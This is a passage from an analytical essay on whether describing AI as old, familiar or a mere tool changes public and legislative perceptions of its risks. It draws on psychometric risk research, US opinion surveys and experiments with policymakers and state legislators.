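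The history of nuclear power fits this explanation. In 1978 it stood out on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth among the 30 items on unknown risk, but it still had the highest average dread rating, and only handguns had a higher risk score. The comparison is rough, because both samples were small, they came from different populations, and nuclear accidents happened in between. But it suggests that a technology can become much less mysterious over 35 years without coming to seem safe, and one sentence in an opening statement would probably change perceptions far less than 35 years of exposure.

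Slovic and colleagues found that dread mattered more to people's views on regulation than how unknown a hazard seemed. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. So a speaker who changed only how unknown AI seemed would probably have a small effect on support for AI laws.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes people more tolerant of hazards over time. Fischhoff's team in 1978 and Fox-Glassman's in 2013 both asked participants whether each hazard's current risk was acceptable. Half of the 1978 judgments were that an item should be safer, compared with about a quarter in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that people had grown used to these hazards and that many of the hazards had become less dangerous. The 1978 participants, whom the original researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded, may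 also have been stricter. Even if familiarity did make people more tolerant, it came from living with the hazards for decades, and hearing that a technology is decades old may not have the same effect.

The 2013 answers also show that the hazards people judge riskiest are not always the ones they most want made safer. On average, participants rated the risk of handguns at 77 but thought it was roughly acceptable. They rated motor vehicles at only 50 but wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. In 1978, the hazards that seemed riskier were usually also the ones people most wanted made safer, but by 2013 that relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. Even if a speaker made AI seem less risky, then, that might not reduce support for regulating it.

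### Other ways a comparison could reassure

The tool claim may have more influence than the age claim because it is about control. In the 2013 data, the scale for control loaded mainly on the dread factor, meaning that people dreaded hazards they couldn't avoid through their own skill or care. A legislator who thinks of AI as an instrument in somebody's hands might dread it less, whether or not it seems new. But in the 1978 data, the same scale loaded mainly on the unknown factor, and when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, controllable hazards scored higher on risk. These surveys therefore don't establish how the tool claim affects judged risk.

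The everyday-use claim reminds listeners of AI's benefits. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that items that gave people personal pleasure had lower risk and dread ratings, and that the effect on risk was much stronger for technologies than for products and activities. They concluded that people don't keep risks and benefits separate, and so give a net score when asked only about risk. They suggested that promoters of a hazardous technology could draw attention to its benefits as well as telling people that the risks are small. A lawmaker who mentions song recommendations and driving directions is drawing attention to AI's benefits, perhaps unintentionally. However, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between benefit and risk across their 30 hazards. Different people rated the two in their survey, which may have removed the mixing that Gregory and Mendelsohn describe.

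Comparisons can also change what else people group AI with. In work described by Slovic and colleagues, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were. People judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, although it had a very different profile on the rating scales. Johnson and Tversky suspected that such similarity affects how people respond to new risks. For example, after somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but apparently not of foods, which were also easy to tamper with.

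If people judge a technology's risk by the category they put it in, comparing AI with GPS could reassure them by grouping AI with harmless gadgets, without making it seem any better understood. Comparing it with nuclear weapons would do the opposite. This explanation fits continuity framing better than the unknown factor does, because speakers offer an example and rarely say how well scientists understand the risks. It also means the weak results for familiarity don't rule out a strong effect from a well-chosen comparison.

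Unknown risk matters a great deal after an accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and large costs for the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took it as a warning that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. To test the idea, they had 21 women rate invented accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died. In another, the steering failed in a new model of car and three died. The number of deaths predicted how much grief the women thought an accident would cause, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted to go into preventing a repeat. Those ratings depended more on whether the accident revealed something about future danger, as a steering defect does.

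In a larger test, 78 students rated how far a small accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning to society. Their ratings correlated more strongly with unknown risk (0.71) than with dread (0.58). Continuity framing may matter most in how lawmakers interpret small accidents. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. A legislator who thinks of AI as ordinary software could treat this as an isolated misfortune of a known type. One who thinks of it as new would be more likely to see a defect that every similar system might share, and to call a hearing. No one in these studies rated AI, so this application is a guess.

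Some critics of psychometric research doubt that private impressions explain much about public fears. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that it neglects the social processes that determine which risks a society worries about. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas went further and argued that disputes about risk are really about whether institutions are legitimate and who gets benefits and hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied that their findings could inform policy without resolving every question. The criticism seems especially relevant to legislators, whose views on AI may depend on whether they trust the companies that build it.

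### Experts, the public and AI

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied the psychometric approach to AI by surveying 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person saw 15 scenarios for the next ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included AI creating many jobs and AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive it was overall. The journal AI & Society published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

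On a scale from −100 to 100, these were the averages in the 2024 version:

| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts know AI best and saw less risk in it, but their familiarity may not be the reason. People who choose a career in AI probably liked it to begin with, and their jobs depend on it. The experts were also much younger than the public, and nearly four-fifths of them were men, compared with about half of the public. The survey had no scales for dread or unknown risk, so it can't show which of the two accounts for the gap.

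Other research that Brauner and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found that people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. Another found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks. These people may also have known more about how the technology fails.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each contribute to a person's overall view. For the public, the formula was

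overall value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

so benefit counted about twice as much as risk. For the experts the weights were −0.195 and 0.623, which makes benefit about three times as important. Putting the public's average ratings into the public's formula gives −3.6 − 12.5 − 3.7, or about −20, close to the actual average.

In the formula, the disagreement between the public and experts about AI's usefulness affects the public's overall score more than their disagreement about its risk. If the average member of the public thought AI as low in risk as the experts did, but changed nothing else, the score would rise from about −20 to −14. If that person instead thought AI as useful as the experts did, it would rise to about −5. The calculation assumes that the ratings cause the overall view, which a single survey can't establish. But it fits the suggestion that everyday examples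 reassure people more by reminding them that AI is useful than by persuading them that it isn't dangerous.

### Experiments that change the message

An experiment can show whether a message changes opinions, whereas surveys show which opinions go together. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from problems that already exist. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits.

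In the Zurich study, headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but didn't distract them from biased decisions and lost jobs, which still worried them much more. So a few headlines can raise people's estimates of AI risk, at least briefly. The results also suggest that people judge different AI risks separately rather than having one general level of alarm. Continuity framing might then make a listener less worried about runaway machines but no less worried about a biased lending program, or the reverse. However, the headlines varied only the harms and benefits of AI, not how old or familiar it seemed.

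The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer to testing a continuity message in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It began with a pilot survey of 250 people. When asked to define AI, some described computation and others described a sentient, autonomous being. Each person then read one of five short definitions. All five described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data to find patterns or connections, and one added that AI has no awareness or consciousness.

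After reading a definition of AI, 21 percent of people in the pilot said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. A single dull sentence about data can apparently make AI seem more like software and less like a person. But everyone read a definition, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice. The questions also measured understanding rather than perceived risk, and someone who stops believing that AI is conscious might still consider it dangerous.

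FrameWorks also tested metaphors in 50 interviews in December 2022, comparing AI to an amplifier, a telescope, a credit score and a high-precision saw. These metaphors show that a familiar comparison need not be comforting. Several use ordinary tools, but FrameWorks chose them to explain how AI can reproduce human bias. In the saw metaphor, a small mistake in the set-up sends the blade further and further off course, so somebody has to correct it early and often. Unlike the usual claim that AI is a tool, this metaphor places much of the responsibility on the developer who set up the machine.

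Campaigners for stronger AI rules have reached a similar conclusion about familiar settings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find which themes would best mobilise the public. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and that vivid cases, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, come easily to mind.

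Two authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people on this subject, and a message that gets people to act may not be the one that most raises their estimate of the risk. But the paper's explanation is a problem for the everyday-use claim, because hearing that AI is already on every phone could remind a parent of the chatbot on a child's phone.

Researchers could test continuity framing directly by adapting the design of FrameWorks's later surveys. Between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read a short text or nothing, then compared their answers. Its texts explained AI and bias. Researchers could instead tell people that AI dates from the 1950s and already gives people directions, then ask how likely and how bad they think the harms of AI are. They would have to ask about route finders and frontier agents separately to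 see whether reassurance about one spreads to the other.

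## What the public counts as AI and how worried it is

Without an experiment on continuity framing itself, the best available evidence comes from public surveys. American surveys show that many people don't count a map app or a film recommendation as AI, so the claim that they already use AI every day often tells them something new. The surveys also show that Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, although far more of them now use it.

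### Which products people recognise as AI

In June 2018, the polling firm YouGov showed 2,000 American adults a list of ten technologies, all of which use AI or machine learning (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI). Each person had to tick the technologies that used "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with the term assigned at random. About 500 people saw each term, and nobody got a definition.

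Of the people asked about AI, 64 percent ticked social robots, 63 percent virtual assistants such as Siri, and 56 percent driverless cars. They mostly passed over software that neither talks nor moves. These are the percentages who ticked the everyday products under three of the words:

| Product | "AI" | "Automation" | "Machine learning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 |
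| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 |

More people thought that recommendations used machine learning (38 percent) than thought they used AI (28 percent), even though anything that uses machine learning also uses AI. There was a similar gap for Google Search.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people ticked so few products partly out of carelessness. Of those asked about robotics, 38 percent didn't tick social robots and 32 percent didn't tick industrial robots, although both names include the word "robots". According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer items. But the survey randomly assigned each person a term, so each group should have had about as many careless people, and carelessness can't easily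 explain the gap between "AI" and "machine learning".

Their other explanations are ignorance (in a 2017 poll, nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI) and the AI effect. The gap fits the AI effect quite well, since some people seem to accept that software learns their tastes without calling it AI. But people who had never heard of machine learning may just have taken the phrase literally, as a machine that learns.

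Changing the word had much less effect on how cautious people were. In a separate experiment in the same survey, 84 percent agreed that AI requires careful management and 82 percent said the same of robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found more recognition of AI when the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 adults six multiple-choice questions in December 2022. One question was which part of an email service uses AI: marking a message as read, scheduling one for later, sorting by date, or identifying spam. Only 51 percent correctly chose identifying spam. More people recognized AI in playlist recommendations (57 percent), security cameras that spot unfamiliar faces (62), product recommendations (64), customer service chatbots (65) and fitness trackers (68). Three in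 ten people got all six questions right, and about as many got two or fewer.

The share of respondents who identified recommendations as AI rose from 28 percent in 2018 to 64 percent in 2022. The question format probably explains much of the difference, although ChatGPT had also come out a few weeks before the second survey. Pew's question implied that one of four options used AI, and the alternatives to recommendations, such as storing a shipping address, were weak candidates. Zhang and Dafoe's participants could leave any box empty. Someone who picks recommendations as the most likely of four options may still not think of Netflix when a politician mentions AI.

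Fifty-three percent of people with a postgraduate degree answered all six questions correctly, compared with 14 percent of those with no education beyond high school. Most members of Congress have degrees, so they probably learn less from the everyday-use claim than many of their constituents would.

The things people can identify as AI also differ from the things they think of first. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the first Pew survey to ask what comes to mind first, conducted among 5,119 adults in February 2026. Chatbots came to mind first for 29 percent, robots and science fiction for 8 percent, and images and videos for 7 percent. Virtual assistants, which were near the top of the 2018 list, came to mind first for 2 percent, and AI agents for less than half a percent. Navigation was not among the twenty categories Pew named.

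In 2018, Hurd offered Spotify as an example of AI in place of a film robot. A speaker who brings up GPS today is more likely to be drawing attention away from ChatGPT, which many listeners have used and which is much closer to the systems legislators are debating.

### How Gallup arrived at 99 percent

The best-known statistic behind the everyday-use claim comes from Gallup (2025), which surveyed 3,975 adults with Telescope in late 2024. In the previous week, 99 percent had used at least one of six common products that contain AI, but only 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product. Gallup describes the remaining 64 percent as unaware. Some journalists reversed the figures, including Tech Brew (2025), which reported that 64 percent had said they used products with AI.

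Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six products as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. Anyone who used at least one counted as an AI user. The total therefore can't be lower than the figure for the most popular product, and adding a product can only raise it. Suppose 60 percent of people used each product in a given week, and using one didn't affect the chance of using another. The proportion who used none would be 0.4 to the sixth power, or about 0.4 percent, so about 99.6 percent would count as AI users.

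The same people tend to use several of these products, while people who are offline use none. But Gallup ran the survey on the web, so all respondents were online. Hardly anyone online goes a week without checking the weather, looking at a map, shopping, streaming something or opening social media.

Gallup had run a similar survey with Northeastern University in autumn 2017, and found that 85 percent of Americans used at least one of six products with elements of AI. Navigation apps alone were used by 84 percent, so the other five products added only one point. The earlier list included smart home devices, and people answered by post, so the rise from 85 to 99 percent is poor evidence that AI spread between the two surveys.

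The 99 percent figure also depends on counting a whole product as AI because some part of it uses AI, as in the GPS example. "Unaware" may be too strong a word for people who don't count it that way. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that there was confusion about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI and intelligent". Most participants recognised Siri and Alexa as AI but were less likely to recognise weather apps, maps and streaming services, according to Semafor's *Gallup Survey* (2025). Some of the 64 percent may understand how a weather app works but not call it AI, and the survey can't distinguish them from people who didn't know it uses AI.

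### Whether worry fell as use spread

If familiarity made people less worried about AI, worry should have fallen as more people used it. The table combines percentages from Gottfried and colleagues with yearly figures on concern from Pew Research Center (2026). Pew asked some of the questions in different months of the same year.

| Year | Have used ChatGPT | Interact with AI several times a day or more | Have heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
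|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – | 37 | 18 |
| 2022 | – | 27 | 26 | 38 | 15 |
| 2023 | 18 | – | 33 | 52 | 10 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 | 40 | 51 | 11 |
| 2025 | 34 | 31 | 47 | 50 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 52 | 9 |

Concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and has hardly changed since, although the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled. So the prediction fails, but the figures also don't support the opposite theory that using AI makes people more worried.

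Changes in question wording probably don't explain this. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, but it had dropped this wording by December 2022, before the jump. In 2026, Pew began asking whether people ever use ChatGPT instead of whether they had ever used it, which would tend to make the growth look smaller.

A bigger limitation is that Pew asks people to weigh their concern about the increased use of AI in daily life against their excitement. Someone can move into the "more concerned" group by becoming less excited about AI, without thinking it any more dangerous.

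The national average also combines opposite trends among age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent. ChatGPT use grew in both groups, so speakers could argue either that familiarity reassures people or that it alarms them, depending on which group they cite.

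Expectations about jobs may partly explain the difference. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69 to 72 percent.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples, all of which found more negative than positive answers about AI. The wording affected the size of the gap. In Pew's survey, 37 percent chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Quinnipiac reported from the same poll in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured.

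People have also become worried about extreme risks. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's participants rated harmful consequences of AI as tied for least likely among 15 global risks over the following decade. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but eight years of growing use does not seem to have made people calm about AI.

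In the same poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, quoted in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Calling AI a tool may therefore not reassure people, because someone can fully accept that description and still be frightened of the people who will use it.

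### Comparing users with non-users

Gottfried and colleagues report chatbot use and opinions about AI for various groups, but they don't break down opinions by chatbot use. The last two columns show the percentages who expect AI to have a negative or positive effect on society over the next 20 years.

| Group | Use chatbots | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66 | 48 | 14 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23 | 35 | 15 |
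| Upper income | 66 | 33 | 23 |
| Lower income | 41 | 40 | 14 |
| Men | 50 | 36 | 22 |
| Women | 47 | 43 | 11 |

Worry about AI seems to depend more on other things than on chatbot use. Young adults and people with high incomes are equally likely to use chatbots, but young adults are much more pessimistic about AI. Women use chatbots about as much as men do but are half as likely to expect a positive effect from AI. Democrats and Republicans also use them at almost the same rate (50 and 49 percent), yet 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans say AI's risks are very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

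Heavy use of everyday products is also only weakly related to views of AI. Gallup found that among people who had used five or six of these products in the past week, 75 percent expected AI to make the spread of misinformation worse, compared with 72 percent of everyone. But 63 percent of these heavy users expected AI to help medicine, compared with 61 percent overall.

The best evidence for the reassuring effect comes from Pew's six-question test, because it measured whether people knew where AI was in their daily lives. Of those who answered all six questions correctly, 31 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 percent of those who got two or fewer right. This fits the everyday-use claim, but the high scorers were also richer, better educated and more often male, and Zhang and Dafoe had found that such people were more supportive of AI. Kennedy and colleagues compared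 the groups without adjusting for these differences. Even the high scorers were more often concerned than excited.

Knowing more about AI may make people more hopeful without making them less worried. In the 2026 survey, 20 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13 percent of those who had heard a little. Nearly equal shares expected it to be bad, at 39 and 41 percent. The main difference was that people who had heard a lot were less likely to say they weren't sure.

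### Why the surveys can't settle the cause

Worry influences whether people choose to use AI. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of those who didn't use chatbots gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45 percent said they didn't trust the answers. If worried people avoid chatbots, users will seem calmer than non-users even if using a chatbot makes nobody less worried. The bias can also go the other way, because 38 percent of employed adults use chatbots at work, and some of them may have little choice.

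The technology also changed while people were getting used to it. Someone comfortable with the ChatGPT of 2023 could reasonably be worried by the agents of 2026, which can do much more. Familiarity may have reassured people while newer systems and news about them made people more worried. These effects could roughly cancel out, which would keep the overall level of worry flat, as it has been in Pew's figures since 2023. The yearly percentages can't show whether this happened or familiarity had no effect.

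Using a chatbot is also very different from learning that a map app contains AI. People who use a chatbot every day see it write a good letter, invent a fact or do part of their job, and can become more or less worried as a result. Learning about the map app gives people a new name for part of a product they already use, but no new experience of AI. They might decide that AI is as harmless as the map, or start to wonder how the app uses their data.

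## What is known about legislators' own responses

In experiments, wording affected politicians about as much as it affected other people, and one reassuring sentence reduced officials' support for banning a technology. Researchers have also studied which emails about AI legislators open and which uses of AI they consider risky. None of these studies compared continuity framing with novelty framing, so the effect of continuity framing on lawmakers has to be inferred. Surveys of the public are an uncertain guide because legislators are better educated than most voters, have staff to brief them and belong to parties with positions of their own. They might see through a comparison between AI and GPS more easily than the public does.

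### Whether politicians are harder to sway

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel several decisions to make and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. One was Kahneman and Tversky's choice between two disease programmes, which some people read about in terms of lives saved and others in terms of deaths. The supporting materials give the estimated percentages who chose the riskier programme:

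| | Told of lives saved | Told of deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 41 | 80 | 39 |
| Citizens | 36 | 71 | 35 |

Only 154 politicians did this task, so the four-point gap between the differences could easily be due to chance. In Israel, where 29 members took part, the wording had a smaller effect, which could also be due to chance. But nothing in the results suggests that politicians as a group resist framing better than voters do.

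In another task, closer to a decision about regulation, the politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit, the other with 5 percent of each. The researchers varied which plan they described as the current one. About two-thirds of the politicians chose the current plan, whichever it was. If legislators favor existing policy in this way, telling them that existing law covers AI gives them a reason to keep the law as it is.

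Politicians differed from citizens in one task. When asked whether to put another $100 million into a business loan programme that had missed its targets, 84 percent of politicians said yes, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Telling some of the politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted an answer made little difference.

The chapter *In "A League of Their Own?"* reports a Dutch experiment in which 211 local politicians and 260 students made largely similar judgments. The experiment included tests of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The claim that people already use AI every day might work partly through this habit, since it brings to mind examples of harmless AI. According to the chapter, though, earlier studies had mixed results on whether politicians make decisions differently from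 other people.

These experiments show that politicians are open to framing in general, but not that a comparison with GPS would sway them.

### One sentence about genetically modified food

A closer parallel is *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), which surveyed 690 American state and local policymakers, some of them legislative staff, about needle exchanges for drug users, a ban on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and rent control. Everyone read a short background text that mentioned a common objection. For GMOs, the objection was that some people think they are unsafe to eat. A randomly chosen group then read one more sentence, stating that scientists at several universities had examined the issue and concluded that the foods are safe.

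Lee then asked what share of the relevant experts held that view and whether the policymaker supported the policy. The table, from Lee's appendix, gives the average shift towards the experts' position on scales from 0 to 1.

| Issue | What the experts concluded | Shift in belief about experts | Shift in policy preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | They don't increase drug use | 0.10 | 0.04 |
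| GMO ban | The foods are safe to eat | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rent control | It doesn't make more affordable housing available overall | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The shift against a GMO ban was about half a point on a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts, and excluding staff barely changed the estimate. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the study "nearly perfectly replicable". This is good evidence that Lee analysed the data correctly, but it was not a new experiment on other officials.

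A brief reassurance about a technology can make policymakers less willing to ban it, at least during a survey. However, changing what they believe doesn't necessarily change the policies they support. Policymakers who read the sentence about needle exchanges gave a higher estimate of expert agreement, but their support for the programmes changed so little that the difference could be due to chance.

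Lee's sentence was probably stronger than continuity framing for two reasons. It stated outright that the food was safe, whereas a speaker who mentions Siri leaves listeners to infer that AI is safe. It also cited scientists who had studied the question. Lee didn't ask policymakers how dangerous they thought GMOs were, so even this study doesn't show that a message lowered their risk judgments.

In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) looked at familiarity more directly, but with a survey of 690 American local officials rather than an experiment. Officials who had used ridesharing apps before the pandemic were more supportive of autonomous vehicles. Familiarity with a related service may have reassured them. But officials who like new technology would be more likely both to use ridesharing apps and to support autonomous vehicles, so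 using the apps may have had no effect on their views.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

The largest experiment on legislators and AI measured what got their attention. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists now at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. The versions differed in two main ways.

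The emails to legislators varied in the kind of information they gave and in their subject. Some told a story, some offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Some emails were about economic and geopolitical competition, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others were about ethics and social effects, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

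Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the control email, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control, 13 would have responded to a story. The expert information raised engagement by about as much. Regardless of party, legislators engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition emails.

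The researchers were surprised that stories worked as well as expertise, since so many efforts to improve AI policy focus on giving lawmakers technical knowledge. If the result extends to hearings, a vivid comparison may hold members' attention as well as a careful explanation of how the software works does.

But clicks don't show how risky legislators thought AI was. A legislator might have opened the Williams story out of alarm or curiosity, or an assistant might have opened it while clearing the inbox. The researchers also didn't vary whether AI seemed old or new. The emails about China and a wrongful arrest both gave reasons to take AI seriously, so the experiment contained nothing like the reassurance in Hurd's remark about Spotify.

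Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were significantly more likely to engage. This fits the suggestion that framing matters most while legislators are still deciding what a subject is about, although these legislators may simply have had more to learn. Engagement was also much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

### What members of Congress tweeted about

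There is evidence about which AI topics members of Congress chose to discuss. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected tweets from 2017 to 2019 and used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (economic growth), ethics (such as bias or privacy) and competition (mainly with China). A tweet could count under more than one frame. The last three columns show the percentage of tweets that used each frame.

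| Source | Messages about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 28 | 28 | 13 |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90 | 68 | 69 |

The newspaper's figures are high partly because an article has far more room for keywords than a tweet.

Schiff then tested whether activity by one group predicted activity by another in the same week. When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. A similar rise in congressional tweets predicted only 2 percent more tweets from the public. Newspaper coverage predicted 13 percent more congressional tweets. In a second model, which used the previous two weeks to predict the next, the public again led Congress and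 not the reverse.

Public tweets about innovation predicted a 20 percent increase in congressional tweets on the same topic. The increases were 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, and neither was statistically significant. Schiff concludes that policymakers may follow the public only when it talks about the economy. That is a little too strong, because the estimates for innovation and ethics are close enough that the real effects could be equal. Schiff also warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since an outside event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet. People who use the hashtag "#AI" also aren't a representative sample of voters.

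The share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Hurd and Baird were comparing AI with Spotify and Siri during those years. Their remarks evidently didn't stop Congress from becoming more interested in the harms of AI, though interest might have grown faster without them. Schiff's keyword lists can't show whether it would have, because they had no category for whether a tweet presented AI as familiar or new.

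### Which uses legislators thought risky

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey that asked state legislators about risk. It received answers from 129 legislative offices between December 2021 and early 2022, about a year before ChatGPT came out. About 2 percent of those invited took part, and people interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

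Every participant first read a definition of AI with examples that included blocking spam and predicting what people will buy online. In effect, they all heard a version of the everyday-use claim. Afterwards 96 percent agreed that AI should be carefully managed, and 73 percent chose the statement that its social and ethical risks are a major concern over one that they "will not be too difficult to address". Since nobody answered without reading the examples, the survey can't show whether they lowered concern. But they clearly didn't remove it. (The same text also mentioned facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, which may have had the opposite effect.)

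Legislators then judged particular uses. These are the percentages who thought the risks outweighed the benefits:

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| Product, news and social media recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Predicting where crime will occur | 51 | 18 |
| Automating work | 30 | 18 |
| Self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |

Recommendations were the most familiar use on the list, and Hurd's example of harmless AI was a kind of recommendation. Yet legislators in both parties were much more likely to see net risk in them than in self-driving cars, which few of them can have used in 2021. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since the one on recommendations mentioned misinformation and political polarisation, while the one on cars mentioned saving lives. Song recommendations would probably have seemed less risky than news recommendations.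 But legislators who use a technology every day have also had time to notice its problems.

The parties also differed more on regulation than on risk. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call the social and ethical risks a major concern (76 and 70 percent). But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. So even if continuity framing made Republicans less worried, many already opposed formal rules for other reasons.

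### How AI became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws to see when AI divided the parties. They argue that early AI bills often won support from both parties because AI had no settled place in politics. Sponsors could attach it to a subject on which the parties agreed and present its dangers without reviving an old dispute.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican named Chaney sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was unbiased. Opponents denied that it was biased, or called the danger theoretical, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped that requirement and focused on the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody outside the company could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature passed the new version unanimously.

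The debate over Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance was about racial discrimination, which had divided the parties long before AI, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, some of the same Republicans supported limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, after a debate that covered a wider range of problems.

From cases like these, Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties are more likely to cooperate when technology seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen a familiar one. Continuity framing would then have a political effect that doesn't depend on fear. Legislators who hear AI described as another instance of discrimination, or another burden on business, know which side they are already on. A bill framed this way could lose Republican votes while Democrats become more determined to pass it.

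Four laws are weak evidence for this, especially because the researchers chose only bills that passed. The cases also differed in who lobbied. The bail insurance industry, which risk assessment software threatened, helped draft Idaho's bill. In Colorado, ten insurance associations testified against the insurance bill or sought major changes to it. Six academics supported the state's limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. Lobbying might have influenced Republican votes more than the framing did.

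Chaney also took the everyday-use claim as a reason to be more careful. He held up his mobile phone at a hearing, said that people had become desensitised to technology, and asked, "What are we going to come to accept in criminal justice?"

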